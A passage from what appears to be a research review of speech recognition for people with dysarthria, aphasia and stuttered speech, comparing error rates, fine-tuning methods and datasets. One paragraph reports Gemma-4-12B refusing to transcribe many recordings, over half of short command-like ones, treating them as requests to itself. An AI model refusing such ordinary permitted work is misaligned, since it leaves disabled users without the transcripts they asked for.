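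All three instructions lowered the OpenAI models' error rates on severely dysarthric speech. GPT-4o's rate fell from 60.1% to between 52.9% and 54.5%, and GPT-4o Mini's fell from 66.0% to about 55%. The shortest instruction worked nearly as well as the longest, so the explanation of dysarthria can't have contributed much.

The instructions probably helped mainly by making the models write in other languages less often. Without an instruction, GPT-4o produced text in another language for 38 of the 284 severe recordings. It transcribed "Usually minus several buttons" as "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", which looks like Welsh. With any of the instructions, neither OpenAI model did this more than 11 times. If the recordings that were now transcribed in English had an ordinary error rate of about 53%, this change would account for roughly 4.5 to 6 points of GPT-4o's 7-point improvement.

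The Gemini models almost never switched language, so they had little to gain in this way. That doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse with instructions. Its error rate on moderate dysarthria rose from 22.5% to 23.2% with the shortest instruction, 24.8% with the second and 27.1% with the longest. The extra text may interfere with transcription, or Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been guessing unclear words fairly well until the longest instruction told it not to. But instructions roughly halved Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors on mild dysarthria, from 7.6% to about 3.6%.

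Alsayegh and Masood attribute the contrast to differences in architecture, but this is a guess, because the models' internal designs are largely secret. They did show that an instruction needs testing on each model, and preferably with each user, before anyone makes it the default.

### Newer models and a larger set of speakers

In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (May 2026), Moure, Pokel and colleagues tested 25 downloadable systems on 11,218 rated recordings from 437 speakers in the Speech Accessibility Project. Several of the systems came out in 2026, including Qwen3-ASR, Cohere Transcribe and the Gemma 4 family.

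Qwen3-ASR had the lowest word error rate, at 13.4%. The rate was 14.4% for Whisper large-v3, released in 2023, and 41.2% for Gemma-4-12B. Newer or larger models were not always more accurate. Qwen3-ASR has 1.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), about a seventh as many as Gemma-4-12B. The study did not test the closed commercial models of 2026, which could do better.

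The average of 13.4% mostly reflects mild dysarthria. Moure and colleagues averaged each recording's clinical ratings and rounded the result to a single severity level. The table shows error rates in percent.

| Severity level | Recordings | Qwen3-ASR | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,519 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 7,111 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 1,436 | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| 4 | 142 | 47.7 | 48.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 73.6 | 80.5 |

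Levels 1 and 2 make up 86% of the recordings. The error rate roughly triples between levels 2 and 3, which could be the difference between a voice assistant that sometimes mishears and one that is hardly worth using. The rise from level 4 to level 5 is even larger in percentage points, but it is based on ten recordings, so someone with severe dysarthria can learn very little from this study, despite its size.

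The levels are also a rough measure of how hard a person is to understand, because they combine imprecise consonants, which directly obscure words, with qualities such as breathiness, which may not. Error rates correlated somewhat more closely with the clinicians' separate ratings of intelligibility than with overall severity.

Error rates also varied widely by diagnosis. Qwen3-ASR got 7.3% of words wrong for people with Parkinson's disease, 17.6% for those with ALS, 22.7% for those with Down syndrome and 33.3% for those with cerebral palsy. Two-thirds of the recordings came from people with Parkinson's disease, so a different mix of speakers would have produced a very different average.

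### Telling the model about the speaker

A person who sees a speech therapist may already have a written description of their speech. This might help a model transcribe them, just as knowing that someone's consonants are imprecise might help a human listener. Moure and colleagues tried this with ten models, first giving them the diagnosis and some general advice, then a full list of clinical ratings.

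Giving the ten main models clinical details didn't help. Four barely changed and five got worse. The tenth, Audio Flamingo 3, seemed to improve dramatically, but only because it switched from describing the audio to transcribing it, and a plain request for a transcript worked equally well. Granite-Speech 3.3, a model outside the main group, did improve, with its error rate falling from 23.7% to 21.3%. Moure and colleagues didn't run the checks that would show whether it was using the clinical details.

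They did run those checks on two other models, replacing the speaker's clinical profile with other text of similar length. The results are error rates in percent.

| Text supplied with the audio | Voxtral-Small | Gemma-4-E2B |
|---|---|---|
| No clinical profile | 13.9 | 30.2 |
| The speaker's own profile | 18.9 | 37.2 |
| The profile of someone with a different diagnosis | 19.0 | 38.3 |
| Unrelated text | 17.0 | 36.1 |
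| More instructions about transcription | 15.3 | 30.2 |

The wrong profile harmed transcription about as much as the right one, and unrelated text harmed it nearly as much. The harm apparently came from the presence of extra text and depended little on its content.

Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe 2.4% of recordings without a profile and about 24% with one. The refusal rate reached 52% for short requests, such as commands to a digital assistant. The model treated these requests as addressed to it and replied that it couldn't fulfil them. When given a profile, other models repeated words in loops, as if imitating the repetitions it described. On this evidence, people gain nothing by disclosing their diagnosis to an unmodified model, and they give up some privacy.

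### What fine-tuning repaired

Fine-tuning worked far better. Moure and colleagues trained Voxtral-Small on recordings from about 80% of the speakers, tested it on the rest, and rotated the groups until they had tested it on everyone. The fine-tuned model is still generic. They trained one version on audio alone and another on a mix of recordings with and without clinical profiles. The table gives error rates in percent.

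| Diagnosis | Speakers | Before fine-tuning | Trained on audio alone | Trained and tested with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 249 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| ALS | 70 | 18.3 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Down syndrome | 21 | 25.7 | 15.2 | 14.1 |
| Cerebral palsy | 97 | 34.7 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| All | 437 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

Training on audio alone halved the overall error rate and helped every group. This is good evidence that much of the gap comes from what is missing in the training data, as the argument about pooled data predicts. However, the researchers kept training and test speakers separate but don't report doing the same for sentences, so the model may have benefited from familiar wording. The error rate on the 21 most severe recordings was still 61.6%. Teleki and colleagues warn that including people in a dataset doesn't prove that a system serves them. In this study, people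 with cerebral palsy supplied about a sixth of the recordings, yet the fine-tuned model still got 18% of their words wrong. The next section covers the further step of training on one person's own voice.

The profiles barely improved average performance. Training with them removed the harm they had caused, but for Voxtral-Small the wrong profile still worked as well as the right one. The version with profiles corrected 17% of the consonant errors and 20% of the vowel errors made by the audio-only version, but made enough new errors to cancel the gain. The improvement was statistically significant only for Down syndrome, and that result comes from only 21 speakers.

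Moure and colleagues nevertheless argue that profiles help with the hardest speech. On recordings where the audio-only version got more than 40% of words wrong, the version with profiles did 11.7 points better, but it did slightly worse on easy recordings. Using profiles only for the hard recordings would lower the overall error rate from 6.65% to 5.99%.

At least part of the reported benefit could come from how the sentences were selected, even if the profiles were useless. Suppose two equally good recognisers make different mistakes at random. If a researcher picks out the sentences that the first got badly wrong, the second will do better on them, because they weren't selected for its mistakes. The second will do worse on the sentences the first got right. The method also needs the correct transcript to decide which recordings are hard, and none of the practical substitutes that the researchers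 tried worked.

### Aphasia and invented text

Aphasia poses a different difficulty because speakers may pause for a long time to find a word. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) examined how OpenAI's Whisper transcribed people with aphasia. Their recordings came from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews in which people talk about their lives, retell fairy tales and describe pictures. Unlike most of TORGO, this speech is spontaneous. The researchers split the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, 5,335 from people with aphasia and 7,805 from a comparison group.

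The researchers ran the segments through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, to find invented text. Whisper's inventions usually changed from one run to the next, while the correct parts stayed the same. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about egg wash. The researchers looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand. They would have missed any invention that was the same both times, so their counts are probably too low.

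"Careless Whisper: Speech-to-Text Hallucination Harms" found hallucinations in 1.7% of transcripts for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the comparison group. Matching the groups by age, gender, education and other characteristics widened the gap to 1.8% against 1.1%. The difference is statistically significant but small. At a rate of 1.7%, someone who dictated a hundred sentences would find one or two with invented text.

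The content was often worse than the frequency suggests. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful, in three overlapping categories:

- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. A remark about a boy taking an umbrella acquired a "terror knife" and several killings.
- 13% made up names, relationships or health conditions. After a sentence about a girl calling her father, Whisper added "That's my daughter."
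- 8% imitated a broadcaster or website, for example by thanking people for watching.

Readers can often recognize and correct an ordinary transcription mistake, such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins". But a complete invented sentence gives them no sign that it is wrong, and it could be attributed to the speaker in a medical record or a job interview.

Koenecke and colleagues propose two causes for the hallucinations. One is that Whisper, like a chatbot, generates fluent text and can keep doing so when there is nothing in the audio to transcribe. The hallucinated phrase "thanks for watching" would fit with training on online videos. The other is long pauses. On average, 41% of each segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the comparison group, and Whisper was more likely to hallucinate on segments with a larger share of silence.

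Pauses seem to explain the hallucinations only in part. Among speakers with aphasia, the average share of silence was nearly the same in segments with hallucinations (42.4%) and those without (40.6%). In the researchers' statistical model, an increase in silence from 15% to 41% would raise the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. Longer utterances also raised the odds, and aphasia appeared to do so independently of pauses and length.

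### Whether later systems still invent text

OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and that December Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments that had caused hallucinations. Only 12 still did, a larger drop than chance would explain. Nine of the 12 came from people with aphasia. A random sample of 250 segments from the full set produced one new hallucination.

They also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The test can't establish that, because they had chosen the segments because Whisper had invented text in them. Another system might invent text on different segments, which this test would not detect.

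Later studies still found the problem. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) reports an error rate of 38.4% for Whisper large-v3 on speakers with aphasia and 25.0% on a comparison group. The worst results came from large hallucinations and from stretches of speech that Whisper wrongly marked as silence. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes Whisper producing text from recordings that contain no speech, which supports the explanation based on pauses. It also lists the phrases that Whisper invents most often so that developers can filter them out, though a filter could also remove those phrases when people really say them.

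Changing the model can reduce hallucinations. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) presents a version of Whisper designed for verbatim transcripts. On the AphasiaBank recordings from *Careless Whisper*, this version produced no harmful hallucinations, but it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. Its developers remove the repetitions by deleting any word timed at less than a twentieth of a second.

Moure and colleagues found that one version of Gemma 4, released in 2026, hallucinated on 3.9% of dysarthric recordings, and on 17.5% when told the speaker's diagnosis. Hallucination here again means an error rate above 100%, which includes badly garbled short sentences and misses short inventions in long ones. The figures therefore can't show whether newer models are better or worse than Whisper was in 2023. Repeating the *Careless Whisper* test on current commercial models would take fairly little work,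 since the recordings and the method already exist.

### Differences between types of aphasia

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services on AphasiaBank. The transcripts date from October 2023. Every service did worse for people with aphasia, with error rates of 12% to 17%, compared with 6% to 9% for the comparison group.

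Averages across the six services ranged from 11.7% for anomic aphasia, a mild form that mainly affects word-finding, to 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe form. The average was 21.5% for Broca's aphasia and 17.8% for Wernicke's. Whisper ranked third of the six for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia, so the best service for one person could be a poor choice for another. Only 12 speakers had global aphasia.

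The lower figure for Wernicke's aphasia doesn't mean that these speakers are easier to understand, since even a correct transcript may not reveal what they meant. Mei and colleagues also removed unintelligible words from the reference transcripts, which was hard to avoid because nobody knew the correct transcription. The error rates therefore leave out some of the speech that listeners find hardest.

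By default, Microsoft's service stopped transcribing during long pauses, so the researchers had to change a setting before testing it. A customer with aphasia might never find that setting, and would then get worse results than those in the benchmark.

They also surveyed seven people with aphasia from a support group. Five said speech recognition worked moderately well for them, one very well and one not well at all. This small sample can't represent everyone with aphasia, but the answers suggest that people may find a system useful even when it makes more errors for them than for the comparison group.

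### How errors affect the speaker's reputation

Viewers can see the errors in subtitles, whereas usually only the user knows when a voice assistant mishears a command. *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026) tests whether viewers think less of a speaker whose subtitles contain errors.

One study took one-minute clips from four talks by South Asian men and used AI to give each speaker either an American or an Indian accent. The 207 American participants each watched two clips, one with accurate subtitles and one with faulty ones, and could hear the speaker throughout. The faulty subtitles came from Google Meet, which got 31% of words wrong on average. That error rate is close to the worst result for moderate dysarthria in the test of commercial systems.

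With faulty subtitles, the speaker's average rating fell from 3.98 to 3.48 out of 5 for the Indian accent and from 3.88 to 3.43 for the American one. Viewers thought the speaker was less clear and less knowledgeable, though the talk was identical. Ratings of the content fell by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Accent made no significant difference, but the artificial American voices may not have sounded fully American.

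None of these speakers had a speech disability, so applying the result to dysarthria or aphasia is an inference. If the same penalty applies, people with dysarthria will face it more often, because their subtitles contain more errors. The penalty could also be larger, because these viewers could hear clear speech that contradicted the subtitles, whereas someone who can't follow a dysarthric speaker may have only the subtitles to rely on. It might be smaller if viewers expect software to make mistakes with an unusual voice. Kadoma and colleagues didn't ask whether viewers blamed the speaker or the software, and an experiment with disabled speakers would need to.

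## Experiments on adapting speech recognition to impaired speech

Moure and colleagues halved a model's errors by fine-tuning it on dysarthric speech, even though the people in the test had supplied no recordings for training. Pooled adaptation trains a recogniser on recordings from many people with impaired speech, so a new user doesn't have to record anything, but hundreds of other people do. Personal adaptation trains it on the user's own speech, which means recording anything from a few minutes to many hours.

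A separate decision is how much of the model to change. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's internal numbers, or weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small correction to them. Most weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix W₀, the corrected version is

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million weights. With r = 8, B and A contain 16,000 between them, so the computer has 1.6% as many numbers to train. LoRA works with pooled or personal recordings. It needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, which brings training within reach of a good home computer.

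### One model for many speakers

The best test of pooled adaptation is a public contest based on the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round. The organisers gave teams about 290 hours of training speech from 369 people. The final test used recordings of 50 other people and left out any sentence that appeared in the training data, so a model couldn't do well just because it had been trained on the same voices or sentences.

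The organisers of the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge ran Whisper large-v2 without adaptation as a baseline. It had a word error rate of 17.8%, compared with 8.1% for the winning entry. In *Fine-tuning Parakeet-TDT for Dysarthric Speech Recognition in the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, Takahashi, Hojo and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose a recogniser that was already very accurate on ordinary speech, fine-tuned it, cut long recordings into sentences and averaged the weights of several trained versions. Only 12 of the 22 teams beat the baseline, so access to the data didn't guarantee an improvement.

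The scoring was lenient because the organisers compared each transcript with two references, one with the disfluencies and one without, and counted the lower error. People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three-quarters of the speech, and the test had too few speakers with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke to report separate results for each condition.

The second round, in 2026, corrected that imbalance. Only 13 of the 193 speakers in its two hidden test sets had Parkinson's disease. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes one entry, a Parakeet model fine-tuned on about 950 hours of speech from over 1,100 people. The model got 11.7% of words wrong on new speakers, compared with 21.5% for the organisers' baseline. That error rate is higher than the 2025 winner's, but the mix of speakers was very different.

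The 2025 winner and its baseline were different models, so the gap between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues tested the same Parakeet model on 41 new speakers before and after fine-tuning. Its character error rate (CER), which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words, fell from 12.2% to 6.1%.

They also grouped 124 new speakers by how badly unadapted Whisper transcribed them, to see who gained most from fine-tuning. On sentences absent from the training data, fine-tuning removed 20% of the errors in the easiest group and 41% in the hardest. The share of characters wrong in the hardest group fell from 51.9% to 30.6%, a large improvement, but the model would probably still be a poor dictation tool for these speakers.

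Speakers in the project often read the same sentences, so a "new" speaker may be reading something the model has already learned from other people. This affects how to interpret almost every result in this field. The table gives the fine-tuned model's character error rate (CER) in percent.

| | Sentence in the training data | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker in the training data | 1.45 | 5.02 |
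| New speaker | 2.58 | 6.42 |

Recognition improved more when the sentence had appeared in training than when the speaker had. The training sentences weren't easier, since the unadapted model did worse on them than on new ones. They were often shorter, though. For new speakers, the adapted model made about 2.5 times as many errors on new sentences as on training sentences, and 1.7 times as many when Nguyen and colleagues matched recordings by length. A test that reuses training sentences can therefore make a recogniser look much better than it will be in conversation.

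Each speaker contributed less than an hour on average to the 950-hour pool, so no single voice had much influence on the model. The table therefore doesn't show that personal adaptation is weak.

Later versions of the entry were also faster. In the live part of the contest, they ran on ordinary processors and produced the final text about half a second after the person stopped speaking, with a CER of about 8%.

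### Training on one voice

Google's Project Euphonia did much of the early work on personal models, recording people with speech impairments and fine-tuning a recogniser for each one. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, Tobin and Tomanek (2022) trained models for 195 people on small amounts of speech. With 18 to 20 minutes of speech each, 79% of speakers reached the error rate the researchers considered good enough for home-automation commands.

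Speakers with severe impairments needed to record more phrases, and even then recognition didn't always become accurate enough. When Tobin and Tomanek used all the recordings they had, recognition met the home-automation target for 69% of these speakers and the conversation target for 52%. Recording extra phrases made little difference for people with mild impairments.

In those projects, a research team built the model using the disabled person's voice. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, built his own. Strangers struggle to follow Condado's speech, but after more than 25 years his colleague Fernando Lobo understands nearly all of it. The two men reasoned that if friends could learn the patterns in his speech, software probably could too.

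Condado wrote 765 sentences in European Portuguese and recorded himself reading them aloud in his office with a webcam microphone. The recordings totaled 3 hours and 22 minutes. He used 85% of them to train two versions of Whisper with LoRA and the rest to choose the best settings, all on a Mac Studio with 64 GB of memory. Lobo, who hadn't seen the original sentences, wrote 100 others for the test, and Condado recorded them on a different day.

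After adaptation to one speaker, the word error rate fell from 30.4% to 12.4% for Whisper large-v3 and from 49.2% to 17.0% for the smaller medium version. Condado and Lobo estimate that repeating this would take a few hours of recorded speech and a couple of days of computing. The training data included the speaker, as a test of personal adaptation requires. The test sentences were new, which makes the result more convincing than many with lower error rates.

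The larger model's character error rate (CER) was only 5.4%, and Condado and Lobo conclude that the remaining mistakes are minor sound substitutions that listeners can resolve from context. That may be true of most of them, but a low CER doesn't establish it, because one wrong letter can turn one person's name into another's.

Condado then wrote a phone app, AVoz, that sends his speech to the Mac, receives the text and reads it aloud in a synthetic voice. This takes 1.85 seconds on average on a local network. He uses it to order coffee and to explain research ideas to colleagues who can't follow his speech. People still hear his own voice first, which he values, and he can repeat himself if the synthetic voice reads out a mistake. Accuracy is noticeably worse in noisy places. The evidence from daily use is his own account. He is an experienced programmer, and it is still unknown whether someone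 without those skills could follow the published instructions.

A German case gives a better idea of how much speech is enough. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) describes a volunteer whose dysarthria came from a viral brain disease. The volunteer read fairy tales aloud at home for 92 hours, with long breaks, and later corrected transcripts in a phone app during everyday use. The table shows the word error rate (WER) in percent for Whisper large-v3.

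| Training speech | Reading aloud | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4 | 109.7 |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8 | 38.0 |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7 | 16.1 |
| All the read speech, about 90 hours | not given | 7.8 |

After 1.4 hours the model handled reading fairly well but still got more than a third of words wrong in everyday use, so a developer who tested only on reading would have stopped too early. The 7.8% error rate may be slightly too low, because the user made the reference transcripts by correcting the app's own output, and any mistake left uncorrected would count as right. Adding the corrections to the training data gave the lowest error rate on reading, 9.7%.

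Huber and colleagues report that having the app to fall back on gave the user the confidence to speak more often. Error rates don't measure this benefit, but the evidence for it comes from one person, who helped design the app.

Personalisation may not always require training. Moure and colleagues cite a proprietary system, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reached a WER of about 5% on the 2025 contest's test data when given a few example recordings from the same speaker. A user could supply examples in minutes, so this method deserves testing with people who have severe dysarthria.

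### Low-rank adaptation and the German child

Two studies from 2025 concern a Swiss child with Apert syndrome, whose speech impairment is structural rather than muscular. In *Adapting Foundation Speech Recognition Models to Impaired Speech*, Pokel, Moure and colleagues (2025) wanted to ask as little of the child as possible, so they recorded 505 German words in a single session with breaks. The words covered a wide range of sound combinations, with extra weight on sounds that mattered in the child's speech therapy. Software then joined the recorded words into sentences that a language model had composed.

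Sentences made by joining recordings of single words worked almost as well as real ones. A model trained on the child's reading and some free speech had a character error rate of 23.4% on other free speech. Adding sentences that the child had read aloud lowered this to 19.9%, and adding joined sentences lowered it to 20.3%. Adding the words in random order lowered it only to 22.5%. If this holds for other people, someone who tires quickly could record single words instead of sentences.

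*Variational Low-Rank Adaptation for Personalized Impaired Speech Recognition* (2025) uses the same child's speech to compare ways of training. Its new method, variational LoRA, learns a range of plausible values for each added weight instead of a single value. Training minimises a weighted sum of transcription error (90%) and a penalty for moving too far from the pattern of the original weights (10%). The penalty should stop the model from learning chance features of a small dataset. The table gives WER in percent on the child's spontaneous speech.

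| Training speech | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Variational LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| About 30 minutes | 70.4 | 66.9 | 56.4 |
| About 1 hour | 66.0 | 58.4 | 50.4 |
| About 1.5 hours | 49.0 | 51.1 | 44.8 |
| About 2 hours | 48.0 | 47.6 | 42.4 |

Variational LoRA did best throughout, especially when little speech was available, but even its best result got two words in five wrong. The kind of mistake may matter as much as the number. When the child listed the Swiss place names "Wiedikon, Enge, Thalwil, Baar", the fully fine-tuned model transcribed them as "Wie die kann, eine, teilweise, war", a string of common German words that makes no sense. The model's language prior seems to have overridden the sound. Variational LoRA produced "Vidikon, Enne, Talwil, Borg", most of which a local reader could probably work out.

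Other comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning have had conflicting results. For Huber and colleagues' volunteer, LoRA gave 15% to 39% more errors than full fine-tuning on the same amount of speech. They suggest that the voice differed too much from ordinary speech for a small correction to be enough. But in the 2025 contest, AdaLoRA, an adaptive version of LoRA, made about 23% fewer errors than full fine-tuning (Wagner, Baumann and colleagues, 2025, *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts*). Researchers also disagree on which part of the model to change. *Hypernetworks for Personalizing ASR to Atypical Speech* (2024) reports halving WER by adjusting 0.03% of the weights, in the part that writes the text, while *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling* (2025) found the best results from training the part that processes the sound.

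No adaptation method is best in every case. LoRA is a sensible first attempt for someone with a home computer and a few hours of recorded speech. If the unadapted recogniser gets nearly every word wrong, full fine-tuning is also worth trying.

### Building a dataset in Akan

Most of this work is in English, and existing models support many other languages poorly or not at all. Whisper doesn't support Akan, which more than nine million people in Ghana speak. In *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in Low-Resource Languages*, Salihs, Wiafe and colleagues (2025) first had to train Whisper on 100 hours of typical Akan speech. The resulting model still got 29.3% of words wrong for typical speakers.

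They then fine-tuned it on recordings from 38 people with speech impairments and tested it on 11 others. The median WER fell from 84.6% to about 70%, and individual speakers' rates ranged from 47% to 85%, all too high for dictating a message. One speaker with a mild impairment had a higher WER than all three speakers with severe ones, partly because transcribers had left out some of this person's repetitions and "corrected" other words. The recogniser may therefore have been right in some places where it was marked wrong.

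Speech therapists and local institutions helped find the 57 participants, 53 of whom had cerebral palsy. Remote recording worked badly because people had unsuitable phones or trouble with the app and nobody was there to help, so the team moved to face-to-face sessions and gave each participant with cerebral palsy a facilitator. Reading aloud also worked badly for many participants. Describing pictures was easier, but the recordings were harder to transcribe because nobody knew in advance what the person would say.

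Wiafe, Ekpezu and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Automatic Disordered Speech Recognition*, describe the enlarged dataset, which contains 14,312 recordings and 50 hours of speech. It covers four causes of impairment very unevenly:

| Cause | Hours |
|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy | 24.5 |
| Stammering | 19.4 |
| Cleft palate | 5.4 |
| Stroke | 0.7 |

All the stroke recordings come from men, and the dataset leaves out the most severe impairments, so a model trained on it may work poorly for some of the people who need it most.

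The team adapted a recording app designed for typical speech, which rejected recordings with more than three seconds of silence. That limit would have excluded many people who stammer, so the new version allowed pauses of any length. Participants gave consent in the app, on a page that explained the purpose, their pay and their right to withdraw. Some participants in the earlier work couldn't read the text prompts, so consent on a screen must have depended heavily on how well staff explained it.

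Eight linguists transcribed the speech. Two listened to each recording independently, and a different pair settled disagreements. Where possible, each linguist worked through a speaker's recordings as a batch, because transcribers understand a voice better with practice. Under the transcription rules, they kept repetitions and stretched words, such as "baaaanku" for "banku", but completed unfinished words, such as "ased" for "aseda". The transcripts are therefore mostly verbatim, with some guesses at what the speaker intended.

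Google's research arm in Ghana funded both projects. Neither publication gives the cost of the work, but the recording time gives some idea of it. Salihs and colleagues report that participants with cerebral palsy needed about four hours, including breaks, to produce 30 minutes of recordings. At that pace, the 24.5 hours of cerebral palsy speech in the larger dataset would have taken nearly 200 hours of supervised sessions, not counting transcription.

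### Personal or pooled?

Few studies compare personal models with pooled models for impaired speech on the same people. *An analysis of degenerating speech due to progressive dysarthria on ASR performance* (2022) did so with four speakers as their speech got worse. The unadapted recogniser was always the least accurate. Personal models generally did best, and the pooled model was often in between.

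The exception shows the main weakness of personal models. The researchers had trained them on early recordings, and the models became less accurate as the speakers' conditions progressed. For one speaker, the personal model ended up almost as poor as the unadapted recogniser and slightly worse than the pooled model. Retraining from scratch and continuing to train the old model both helped at the most severe stage, though the researchers tried them with only two people. But someone with ALS may have to make new recordings just when speaking has become exhausting. An app that saves corrections during normal use, like the one Huber and colleagues built, would spread that effort out.

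A personal model can also become worse at recognizing other people's speech. In the German study, WER on typical speech rose from 6.2% to 7.8% after full fine-tuning and to 7.1% after LoRA, but hardly changed after variational LoRA. Full fine-tuning on English recordings of dysarthric speakers roughly doubled the errors on typical speech. This hardly matters in an app like AVoz, which has to recognize only one person's speech, but it would matter in meeting captions or if a company adapted the model that serves all its customers. LoRA has an advantage in meeting captions because it leaves the original weights unchanged, so the software can switch the correction off when someone else speaks.

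It makes sense for most people to try a pooled model first and record their own speech only if that model doesn't work well enough. People with mild dysarthria may never need to record, but those with severe dysarthria probably will, and they could begin with the sentences they use most. Nguyen and colleagues' model had a CER of only 0.75% on sentences that the same person had already recorded for training. As a compromise, Wagner and colleagues gave a pooled model a numerical summary of each speaker's voice, which consistently lowered WER.

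### Who controls the recordings

A recording of impaired speech can identify the speaker and reveal a health condition. Condado and Lobo point out that European data protection law has stricter rules for health data and for voice recordings used to identify a person. They kept everything on Condado's own computer for this reason. They argue that disabled people shouldn't have to give up more privacy for the same service, since people with typical speech can use a recogniser without handing over hours of recordings.

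Huber and colleagues' app sends audio to a remote server, which is faster than running the model on the phone but needs an internet connection. They have also published their volunteer's recordings, with consent. The Speech Accessibility Project requires researchers to sign a data-use agreement, and the 2025 organisers kept the test recordings on a private server. The Akan dataset is open to anyone, which is valuable for a language with so little data. But the right to withdraw is weaker once strangers have downloaded copies, and deleting a recording doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

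Contributors to pooled datasets are not guaranteed a useful recogniser in return. Projects could offer each contributor a personal model, or at least access to the model trained on the pooled data.

### What people can use now

Google turned its research into an Android app, Project Relate, which it announced in late 2021, according to 9to5Google's *Google's Project Relate gets wider Play Store availability, Material You redesign*. The user uploads recorded phrases, and Google uses them to train a personal model. Google's *Help center* says this can take up to 24 hours, after which the user receives a recognition score and can dictate into other apps, including Google Docs and email. It advises people who use speech therapy techniques while recording to keep using them afterwards, since the model is trained on the recorded voice. The app is the easiest option for someone without technical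 help, but it requires giving the recordings to Google.

Project Euphonia has also released an open-source toolkit, which includes both an app for recording phrases and the code for training a model. Condado and Lobo say the toolkit is aimed at developers and depends on Google's cloud services by default. They have published their own code and instructions, and the code runs on a home computer.

Pooled models are also available, such as dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-all*, a downloadable recogniser fine-tuned on all the Speech Accessibility Project recordings its developer could obtain. Someone still has to install it and connect it to a phone or computer, and a person who has trouble typing may need help with that. Akan speakers have a public dataset to build on, but the adapted model Salihs and colleagues tested is still far too inaccurate for everyday use.

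## Tests with stuttered and disfluent speech

Anyone who scores a recogniser on stuttered speech first has to decide what counts as a correct transcript. The Akan transcribers kept repetitions but completed unfinished words. Other projects choose differently, and the choice can change which recogniser scores best.

### Two correct transcripts

*What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) uses two transcripts of the same stuttered speech to show why a single score is misleading. Suppose a man who stutters says "and i got i i got it". One recogniser produces the verbatim transcript, which has seven words, and another produces the intended one, "and i got it", which has four.

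| Output | Scored against the intended transcript | Scored against the verbatim transcript |
|---|---|---|
| "and i got it" | 0% | 3 deletions in 7 words, 43% |
| "and i got i i got it" | 3 insertions in 4 words, 75% | 0% |

Someone dictating an article would want the disfluencies left out of the transcript, but a speech therapist looking for the words that trigger a stutter would want them kept in.

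The same three words produce an error rate of 75% in one column and 43% in the other, because the verbatim transcript is longer. A recogniser's two scores therefore aren't directly comparable. It is safer to compare different recognisers against the same reference transcript.

Toyin and colleagues reviewed papers from the main speech conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found only one that scored speech recognisers against both verbatim transcripts and transcripts of what the speaker intended to say. In most of the papers, researchers used the intended version, often without saying so.

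A verbatim reference is also hard to write because people, like recognisers, mishear disfluent speech. Wepner, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *What the Filler?*, gave the same disfluent utterances to 54 people and nine recognisers. Both groups had less trouble with fillers such as "uh" than with other disfluencies. Intended references also have problems, such as the "uh" left in one of the examples that Toyin and colleagues print.

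### Eleven recognisers, scored twice

In June 2026 Toyin and colleagues published a test of 11 downloadable recognisers on 3,430 samples from FluencyBank, a collection of recordings of people who stutter. The samples came from interviews, so the speech was spontaneous. The table gives the WER in percent for nine of the recognisers.

| Recogniser | Uses the words it has already written | Intended | Verbatim |
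|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | yes | 13.85 | 21.95 |
| Whisper large-v3 | yes | 16.13 | 25.01 |
| NVIDIA Transducer | yes | 23.84 | 28.30 |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | no | 25.60 | 25.49 |
| NVIDIA CTC | no | 27.43 | 17.20 |
| NVIDIA QuartzNet | no | 30.75 | 28.10 |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | no | 34.26 | 34.75 |
| HuBERT Large | no | 39.00 | 34.73 |
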